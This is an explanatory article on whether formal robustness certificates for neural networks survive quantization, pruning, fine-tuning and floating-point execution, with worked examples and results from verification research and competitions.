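# Do verified properties of neural networks survive fine-tuning, quantization and continued training?

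## What does a proof about a neural network cover, and how do deployed networks change?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then determine what the network computes. Over the past decade, researchers have built programs that prove statements about such functions, for instance that no slight alteration of a photograph will change the label an image classifier gives it. Developers of large language models gather looser evidence by testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. Both kinds of evidence apply to one particular set of weights, but the networks people use rarely keep that set. Engineers round the weights to save memory, delete some of them, train them further on new data and move them to other machines. Researchers in formal verification, model compression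 and AI safety therefore share the problem of whether a proof or test result still holds after such changes, and how to produce one that does.

### What a verifier proves

Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the complete list of weights. A certificate is a proof of a statement with this form:

*for all inputs x in a set D, the property holds of f with weights θ.*

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write the statement almost exactly this way in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and they define θ as a vector of constants. "For all" applies only to x. Replacing θ with new weights θ′ therefore gives a different statement, which the old proof doesn't cover. The changed network may well still have the property, but nobody has proved that it does.

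The set D and the property together form the specification. In the most common specification, local robustness, D contains every input within a small distance ε of a given example, and the property is that the correct class keeps the highest score. Other specifications concern physical quantities. For example, the ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, issue turn advisories to aircraft, and their specifications cover ranges of the five numbers describing the aircraft's situation.

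Even hard tests cannot replace a proof here. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small digit classifier with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. After 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed images found one that the network classified as a "two".

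A verifier is sound if every property it verifies is true, and complete if it verifies every true property. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how practical tools trade completeness against speed. An incomplete verifier computes a region guaranteed to contain all the network's outputs, and returns "unknown" if that region is too large to determine whether the property holds. A complete verifier continues by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. For networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero), the verification problem is NP-complete, and the splitting can take exponential time in the worst case.

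*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a flawless proof of robustness shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, the proof can guarantee that it gives the same wrong answer for all nearby images.

### The margin, and a worked example

A robustness proof must show that the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the best rival's, stays positive everywhere in D. The simplest sound way to do this is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues turned into a practical training method. IBP replaces each number in the computation with an interval, described by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b maps the centre to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute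 value. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. At the last layer, it compares the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bound on each rival's. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

A classifier with two inputs and two weights is small enough to do by hand. It picks class A when

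g(x) = 0.26·x1 − 0.24·x2

is positive, and class B otherwise. At x = (1, 1) the value of g is 0.02, so the answer is A. Now let each input move by up to 0.03. The centre of the output interval is 0.02 and its radius is 0.26·0.03 + 0.24·0.03 = 0.015, so g lies between 0.005 and 0.035. The low end occurs when x1 has dropped to 0.97 and x2 has risen to 1.03:

0.26·0.97 − 0.24·1.03 = 0.2522 − 0.2472 = 0.005.

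The worst margin is positive, which certifies class A for every point in the square. By the same arithmetic, the radius reaches 0.02 when the inputs may move by 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, so any smaller movement is safe.

Every line of that calculation uses the two weights. If retraining changed them to 0.27 and 0.23, the worst margin would improve to 0.025, but we would have to redo the calculation to know that. Rounding the weights also requires a new calculation, and the worst margin can shrink.

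IBP is exact for a single layer. With more layers, it overestimates the range of possible outputs because it ignores how the quantities it bounds depend on one another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs, x1 and x2, between −1 and 1, from which a first layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2. The sum of y1 and y2 is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2. IBP uses only the separate bounds on y1 and y2, which are each −2 to 2, so it bounds the sum between −4 and 4, twice the true width. An interval that is too wide can prevent IBP from certifying a property that holds, but it can never produce a false certificate.

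Gowal and colleagues tightened the bounds by including the worst-case scores that IBP computes in the training loss. This trains the network both to be robust and to be easy to prove robust. A later change to the weights that ignores both aims could leave the network robust but make its bounds too loose for the fast IBP verifier to prove it.

Researchers summarise verification results over a test set as certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is well below ordinary accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* for image classifiers trained with current methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. When each pixel may change by up to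 2/255 of its range, one seven-layer network has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. For the same design trained and checked at 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. Part of the gap arises because the verifier runs out of time. At 2/255, it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer on 6.58% of the test images, which count as uncertified.

### How large a network can be

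The competition, held every year since 2020, is the best single record of what verifiers can handle. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, on networks of about 13,000 weights, with a limit of under two minutes per problem. Some of these problems took days when researchers first posed them. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 80% of 200 problems. It also proved all 18 properties for the largest network, VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

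Weight count is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Some of the VGG16 properties allow just one pixel to change, so the verifier has only a small set of inputs to cover. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify for their size. One of the competition's benchmarks uses two image-classifying transformers, which its designers kept to between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A rival tool reported all 200 as proved, but the designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark would be poor at exposing an unsound verifier.

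Even if a verification method is sound on paper, the program that implements it can still have bugs. Eight of the competition's thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, many of them traceable to a single late bug, while the winning tool gave one.

### What is proved and what is only measured

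No one has a certificate that a large language model refuses harmful requests. One obstacle is the number of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every text up to a given length to establish a claim about all of them. The number of texts grows exponentially with the length. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts.

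A verifier that looks inside the network, such as IBP, does not have to enumerate inputs, but the network's size and architecture still limit what it can verify. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied formal methods to language models with up to about two billion weights, but had to treat each layer separately because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on all of GPT-2 (124 million weights). They test whether the predicted next token stays the same under very small changes to the input. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, 54% of samples passed at a radius of 0.002, but some of the verdicts were false. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false verdicts, but the pass rate fell to 40%. Because the factor was tuned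 against observed errors, the guarantee is closer to a careful measurement than to a proof.

A proof also needs a precisely stated property, such as "the correct class keeps the highest score". "The model refuses harmful requests" is not precise enough, because no formula defines which requests are harmful or which answers are refusals. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that provable guarantees do not yet exist for most defences of language models, including alignment techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

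*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to rigorously bound the probability of rare harmful outputs, but makes no claim about any individual output. Another approach is to verify a small network placed beside the large one. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a separate language model turns sentences into vectors, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights sorts the vectors, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and disproving it in 662. The proofs cover the classifier and certain boxes of vectors. If someone replaces the model that produces the vectors, the boxes no longer correspond to the sentences they came from, even though the classifier's weights are unchanged.

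So robustness can be proved for small and medium-sized networks, while the safety behaviour of language models is measured. Measurement produces no certificate that a change of weights could invalidate, but the test result still applies only to the weights θ that were tested. Anyone who relies on the result already assumes that the model will behave on users' prompts as it did on the testers' prompts. After the weights change, they must also assume that the new model, which nobody has tested, behaves like the old one.

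### How networks change after the proof

Quantization stores the weights, and often the intermediate values too, in fewer bits. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) describes the typical case as a move from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, and cites methods that take language models down to 3 or 4 bits. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest point on a grid. If the grid points are q apart, no weight within the grid's range moves by more than q/2, but nearly all the weights move at once.

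Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole units. We can describe this as multiplying θ, entry by entry, by a list of ones and zeros. The remaining weights don't change, and each deleted weight changes by its own magnitude, which is why many methods delete the smallest. Engineers often train the network a little more afterwards to recover lost accuracy.

In full fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Every weight can change, and the standard procedure doesn't limit by how much. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now typical for language models, trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to W. GPT-2 works with vectors of length 768, so a square matrix at that width has 589,824 entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 12,288. The product of the two thin matrices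 is still a full 768 by 768 matrix, so it can change every entry of W by any amount, although the low rank restricts the pattern of the changes.

Continued training resumes the original training process on new data, often at a much larger scale than fine-tuning, and produces the next version of the model. It is hard to predict how far the weights will move.

Changing the hardware or software can also change a network's outputs slightly, even when θ stays the same, because computers round intermediate results and different machines add the same numbers in different orders. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network, which most verifiers analyse, from the deployed one, which depends on both θ and the environment that runs it. The competition's organisers fixed one version of one software library for checking counterexamples, because borderline cases can give different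 results in other environments.

These changes accumulate. A company might download a model, fine-tune it with LoRA, merge the adapter into the weights, quantize the result to 4 bits and serve it on hardware the developer never used. A certificate for the downloaded weights would no longer apply after the first step that changed them.

### What a lasting guarantee would have to state

A persistent guarantee covers changes to the network as well as inputs, stating that *for every permitted change and all inputs x in D, the property holds of the changed network.* To be useful in practice, it must specify the property, the class of changes that the property survives, and what keeps actual changes within that class.

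An ordinary certificate is the limiting case in which the class allows no change to the weights, so comparing two files is enough to check that θ is unchanged. A wider class is harder to certify because the worst margin must stay positive over many weight settings as well as many inputs, and a margin of 0.005 leaves little room for the weights to change.

A proof about a class of changes covers a modified network only if the change falls within that class, and people tend not to explain what keeps it there. Rounding weights to a grid of step q moves each weight by at most q/2, as long as none lies beyond the grid's ends, so quantization automatically stays within the class "no weight moves by more than q/2". Fine-tuning has no such automatic limit, but a developer who runs the training can impose one, for instance with a program that pulls the weights back whenever they stray too far. Once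 the weights are public, anyone can train them without that step, and the proof then guarantees the property only if the change stayed in the class.

Measured properties can be described in the same three parts, but the evidence for each is weaker. If a laboratory fine-tunes a language model in twenty ways and finds that it still refuses harmful requests, it has tested only a sample of the class of changes, using a sample of the possible inputs. For a change of hardware, the class has to consist of the environments in which the model runs, because the weights stay the same.

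## Does a proof hold when the same weights run on real hardware?

A certificate can be false before anyone changes the weights. Most verifiers analyse a theoretical network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation.

### Rounding and the order of additions

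Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that the representable numbers are 2 apart. The processor therefore has to round 2^53 + 1, and by default it rounds to 2^53. Working from left to right,

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1.

Szász and colleagues use sums like the following to show that the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision (32 bits), 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. The reordered sum 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. The result also depends on the format, since the first sum gives 1 in double precision.

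A neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs in a batch. On parallel hardware the order can also change between runs, so the same weights and input can give different outputs.

Rounding can break simple properties. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it sometimes does, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The computed value is 0.9375 at x = 15 and drops to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

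Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published early attacks that exploit such errors. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for input changes that altered a model's answer despite being just inside the certified radius, the distance within which no change should do so. They succeeded more than half the time against random linear classifiers, and up to 15% of the time against a neural network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Those rates rely on distances computed with rounding. When the distances were rigorously bounded, the rates fell, but not to zero. Shrinking every radius by a small constant does not solve the problem, because the error depends on the data and the model, and some attacks still worked after a reduction of 0.1. Jin and colleagues proposed computing the radius with intervals, rounding lower bounds down and upper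 bounds up. This accounts for rounding in the certifier's arithmetic, but not for the rounding that happens when the network runs.

### The theoretical network and the deployed network

Szász and colleagues write the deployed network as r(x; θ, E), where E is the environment: the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware and the possible orders of operations. If the order can vary, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that could occur. A proof about the deployed network has to establish that

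*for all representable inputs x in D and all outputs in r(x; θ, E), the property holds.*

A verifier is theoretically sound if it never declares a false property of f(x; θ) true, and practically sound if the same holds for r(x; θ, E). Running a theoretically sound verifier at higher precision doesn't make it practically sound, because its bounds still describe the theoretical network f(x; θ).

Interval bound propagation can produce bounds that exclude the hardware's output if the verifier and the hardware add numbers in different orders. Suppose a network adds 2^53, 1 and −2^53 in double precision. A verifier that computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 has nothing to round, so its interval is the single point 1. A machine that computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53 and outputs 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used the machine's order, it would have rounded 2^53 + 1 outwards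 to an interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and its final interval of 0 to 2 would have contained both results.

Szász and colleagues prove the general version. With outward rounding, the interval contains the exact value whatever order the verifier adds the numbers in. Its lower bound also holds for the deployed network if the verifier uses the order that gives the lowest output, and its upper bound holds if the verifier uses the order that gives the highest. But if the deployment environment allows every order, there is always some combination of input and verifier order for which the interval misses a possible output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably find the order that gives the lowest or highest output, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. More refined methods, which carry formulas through the network instead of plain intervals, have the same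 problem because they reduce to interval arithmetic when applied to a simple sum.

To test existing tools, the researchers built digit classifiers whose behaviour changes with the environment. With the same weights, such a network could score 98.11% in one environment and 0.11% in another. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of the 100 test images. All eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) missed behaviour that depended on number precision. Of three networks whose behaviour depended on the order of operations, all eight tools missed the hardest, the first four also missed the middle one, and none missed the easiest. The hardest network's misbehaviour is possible but did not occur in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

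These networks were designed to deceive, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary network violates its certificate. Better evidence comes from a simpler kind of certifier.

### A certifier with its own proof

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, then a margin of m certifies every input closer than m / L to the original. For the two-weight classifier in the previous section, L is √(0.26² + 0.24²), or about 0.354, so the margin of 0.02 certifies every point within a straight-line distance of about 0.0565. For a deep network, a certifier can multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. The product is usually larger than the true constant, which loses some valid certificates but creates no false ones, whereas an underestimate of L does create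 false ones.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found such an underestimate in a certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This barely affects the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, they found adversarial examples (altered inputs that change the answer) within that radius.

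The cause was a programming error, not rounding. The program estimated a layer's stretching factor by repeatedly applying the layer to a vector and rescaling the vector to length 1 each time. To avoid dividing by zero, it divided by the length plus 10^−9. When a layer's weights are small, the vector can be much shorter than 10^−9, so the rescaled vector is too short and the estimate is too low. Even without the error, this method approaches the true factor from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

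Rounding caused a separate flaw in the same program. For a network with weights of about 10^−38, close to the smallest numbers that single precision can represent at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified every output at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code certifies an output only if it is robust. The code uses exact fractions and approaches each stretching factor from above. On an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds. However, the proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact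 arithmetic.

### Allowing for the network's own rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make a robustness certificate false even though the Lipschitz bound behind it overestimates the network's sensitivity. For each of the three image classifiers from the earlier work, a search found 30 false certificates from the formally verified certifier. Their radii were only about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. At the usual radii, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for these networks.

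Murray then modified the networks so that very large intermediate values appeared and cancelled out. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates and 370 (7.9%) of those for the CIFAR-10 network. False certificates at useful radii seem rare in ordinary networks, though the search could have missed some. But someone who supplies the weights can produce them deliberately, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect them.

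A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't solve this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant L of the exact network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. If m̂(x) is the margin that the machine computes at x, the network is certified at radius ε when, for every rival class,

m̂(x) − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

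E_centre bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof subtracts E_centre from the computed margin at x to get a lower bound on the exact margin there. It then subtracts L·ε to get a lower bound on the exact margin at any input x′ within ε of x, and finally subtracts E_ball to get a lower bound on the margin the machine would compute at x′.

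The allowances hold for any order of additions, so there is no need to find the worst order. A loose but easily computed bound on the rounding error of a sum is roughly the number of additions, times the largest relative error of one operation, times the sum of the numbers' magnitudes. For 2^53, 1 and −2^53 in double precision, that is 2 × 2^−53 × 2^54 = 4, so the computed result must lie within about 4 of the true value, 1. This range covers both 0 and 1, the results that different orders give.

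This certificate covers any machine that rounds each operation separately to the nearest representable number and doesn't replace very small results with zero. The activation function must also introduce no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of sigmoid. The certifier itself checks that no number grows too large for the format.

Whether a real system meets these conditions has to be tested. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces very small single-precision results with zero. A pen-and-paper proof extends the theory to that case with slightly larger allowances. The theory doesn't cover fused operations (several steps combined into one) or the specialised routines of AI accelerators. Murray checked the main theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that applies it is an unverified Python program.

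The main drawback is that some certificates are lost. The last column of the table gives the result when the certifier also runs the network in double precision and uses measurements from that run to tighten the allowances.

| Test data | Radius | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
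| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is largest for CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large relative to the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. The extra computation takes a few milliseconds per input, plus 19.5 seconds to compute the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 network.

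The number format matters more. In double precision the allowances eliminate no certificates, while in 16-bit half precision the method certifies nothing. A half-precision operation can have a relative error of 2^−11, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Their product is 1.5, so the allowance for a single sum can exceed the sum of its terms' magnitudes.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and a fixed order

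Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no value exceeds the available range. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool that uses this format to guarantee a maximum error. Given a trained network, the range of each input and the largest acceptable error, Aster chooses how many bits to use for each value.

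For a simulated car's controller with 500 hidden neurons and a permitted output error of 0.001, Aster took just under 50 seconds to choose widths between 18 and 34 bits. On a configurable chip, the resulting code ran in 27 machine cycles, compared with 178 for code from an earlier tool with the same kind of guarantee. If a safety proof for the exact controller allows for an output error of 0.001, it also covers this implementation.

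The guarantee assumes that inputs stay within their declared ranges and that the hardware carries out the chosen integer operations. Lohar and colleagues tested it on small feed-forward controllers, but deeper networks are harder. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) applied a proven error bound to ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. The bound tended to grow with each layer, and the researchers abandoned this kind of analysis as not useful in practice.

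The remaining option is to control the order of operations. If a machine always performs the same operations in the same order, with known precision and rounding, then interval bound propagation that follows the same steps is practically sound. Szász and colleagues suggest this approach but haven't built a verifier that uses it, so nobody has measured its overhead. It would require complete knowledge of the environment, because a new library version, another processor or a different batch size could change the order. The same weights would then need a new proof.

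Verifying the program's source code is one way to specify the operations precisely. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 verification tasks in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks and an incorrect one on 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even C code doesn't determine every output, because functions such as tanh can return slightly different values in different math libraries. Giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions barely improved the results.

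## Why can rounding or deleting weights void a robustness certificate?

Rounding a network's weights, or deleting some of them, produces a different function, which the original certificate doesn't cover. Whether the new function still has the certified property depends on how far the change can move the outputs and how large a margin the original network had.

### Rounding the two-weight classifier

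The small classifier from the first section picks class A when 0.26·x1 − 0.24·x2 is positive. At the point (1, 1), with each input free to move by 0.03, its worst margin is 0.005. Suppose an engineer rounds both weights to the nearest multiple of 0.1. They become 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst margin rises to

0.3·0.97 − 0.2·1.03 = 0.291 − 0.206 = 0.085.

With the finer step of 0.05, both weights become 0.25, and the worst margin is

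0.25·0.97 − 0.25·1.03 = −0.015.

The certified property is now false. Even the unaltered point (1, 1) scores 0, so the classifier assigns it to class B. Rounding to the coarse grid happened to move the two weights apart, while rounding to the finer one moved them together. A grid of step 0.02 contains both original weights, so rounding to it leaves them unchanged. The property therefore holds at step 0.1, fails at 0.05 and holds again at 0.02.

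On binary grids, too, using more bits can make the network less safe. With one bit after the binary point, the weights become 0.5 and 0, and class A is safe. With two to five bits, both weights round to 0.25 and the property fails. With six or more bits, it holds again.

Rounding is always safe if the step is small enough. An error of up to d in each weight can lower the worst margin by at most 0.97d + 1.03d = 2d, so a margin of 0.005 tolerates any error below 0.0025. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so any step below 0.005 is safe. With coarser steps, whether the property survives depends on the weights' exact values. Larger networks tolerate less error per weight. If a neuron has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, errors of size d in its weights can shift its sum by up to 784d, although errors of opposite sign usually cancel much of that.

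### Carrying a margin from one network to another

For deep networks, comparing outputs is easier than comparing weights. Suppose that, for every input in the certified set, each output score of the compressed network is within τ of the original's. The correct class's score can then fall by at most τ and a rival's can rise by at most τ, so the robustness guarantee carries over if the certified margin is above 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to transfer a proof from a pruned network to the larger original, and the same argument works from the original to the pruned network.

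τ is hard to find because it has to hold for every input in the set. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the gap between a network and its integer version using zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Sharing the unknowns preserves dependencies that interval bound propagation (IBP) loses. In the earlier example where IBP doubled the range of y1 + y2, a zonotope gives the exact range. Rounding adds a new unknown, which typically shifts the value by up to half a grid step.

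On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, their basic method was about 300 times faster than an established method that tracks linear dependencies. A slower version gave error bounds that were 70–85% narrower than the established method's on the two smallest input regions, but wider on larger ones.

For some architectures, a single number determines how much weight error a guarantee can tolerate. Monotone operator equilibrium networks find their output by repeating a calculation until the result settles, and a margin computed from the weight matrix guarantees that it will. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, derived a condition on the weight error under which this guarantee still holds. On MNIST, the networks failed to settle after rounding to 3 or 4 bits and settled at 5 bits or more, as the condition predicted.

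### Robust at 7 bits, attackable at 9

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that a network can lose robustness and then regain it as the number of bits increases. Its example network has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. One bit after the binary point is enough to store all the weights exactly, so rounding affects only the network's intermediate results. With one or three fractional bits, the network assigns the same class to every input between 1/2 and 5/2. With two, it assigns a different class to at least one input in that range.

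They then looked for the same effect in a digit classifier with 890 neurons. They trained it on MNIST in floating point and converted it to integer versions with 6 to 10 bits. An exact solver searched for attacks that changed each pixel by at most one grey level on 200 test images, and by at most two on another 100. A separate verifier, Reluplex, checked the real-valued network. The comparison covers the 244 images on which every check finished in time. The real-valued network was robust on 91.4% of them.

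| Bits | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust only before quantization | Robust only after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 6 bits, a proof about the real-valued network would have been wrong about the integer network for a quarter of the images. Most of these failures are ordinary errors, since the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the images before they were altered. The 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits is a single image. Overall robust accuracy never fell as bits were added, but some images that were robust at 7 bits were vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10.

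Properties other than robustness can also degrade without ordinary tests detecting it. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores, then computed the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differed only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6.

More recent measurements show much larger losses of certified accuracy. Xu and Singh quantized a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained for certified robustness but not for compression. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, its certified accuracy fell from 62.83% to 31.25% in a 16-bit format and to 17.86% with 8-bit integers. Its ordinary accuracy fell much less, from 79.21% to 68.28% at 8 bits. For pixel changes of up to 8/255, its certified accuracy fell from 35.13% to 1.12% at 8 bits.

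These figures may overstate the usual loss. Moving to a 16-bit format normally has little effect on a classifier's accuracy, but here accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, so the rounding procedure may be part of the cause. With a different network on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset, 8-bit rounding reduced certified accuracy only from 18.67% to 16.45%.

### Why integer networks are harder to verify exactly

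The safest response is to verify the quantized network itself, but the best methods for real-valued networks don't transfer well. A ReLU has two straight pieces, and once a verifier fixes which piece each ReLU is on, the network becomes linear and linear programming can check it efficiently. A layer of an integer network multiplies and adds integers, rescales the sum, rounds it and clips it to the available range. This turns the activation function into a staircase with up to 255 steps at 8 bits, and each extra bit roughly doubles that number.

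Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) explain in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* that the sloping lines many verifiers use as approximations are a poor fit for the steps that rounding creates. Interval bound propagation (IBP) still works because rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, but its bounds can be loose.

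Exact solvers instead translate the integer operations into a formula about individual bits. For the 890-neuron classifier, the median solving time grew from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić simplified the formulas in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), partly by using interval bounds to remove cases that cannot occur. On a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 weights, their method settled all 99 problems at the smallest attack radius, but only 54 of 97 at four times that radius.

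They also proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is strictly larger.

The proof translates logical formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" into verification problems. If a formula has k "for all" variables, the network uses numbers 2^k bits wide, so one number can list a variable's value in all 2^k cases. The problem statement stays short because it gives only the width, which takes about k bits to write.

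Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that quantization itself doesn't make verification harder, although many readers inferred from the above that it does. With linear specifications, which are enough to express robustness, verification is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks. It is also NP-complete with bit-level specifications if the weights are already quantized, because a counterexample is then short enough to check by running the network.

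The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the specification is bit-level and the bit width is supplied separately and can be very large. Deployed networks typically use 4, 8 or 16 bits, so the theorem doesn't explain why they are hard for solvers to verify. The staircase activations are a more likely reason.

### What deleting weights does

Deleting the smaller weight, 0.24, from the two-weight classifier leaves 0.26·x1. The worst margin around (1, 1) becomes 0.26·0.97 = 0.2522, so the classifier still assigns every input in that region to class A.

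At the input (0.2, 1), the original classifier computes 0.052 − 0.24 = −0.188 and picks B, while the pruned one computes 0.052 and picks A. With inputs free to move by 0.03, the original certificate for B had a worst-case margin of 0.173. Pruning voided it even though that margin was about 35 times the one at (1, 1), where the certificate survived.

In larger networks, the effect depends heavily on whether engineers retrain after pruning. Xu and Singh removed 70% of the weights from their trained CIFAR-10 classifier, choosing the smallest in each layer, and certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 62.83% to 57.27%. Removing whole units instead lowered it to 54.92%.

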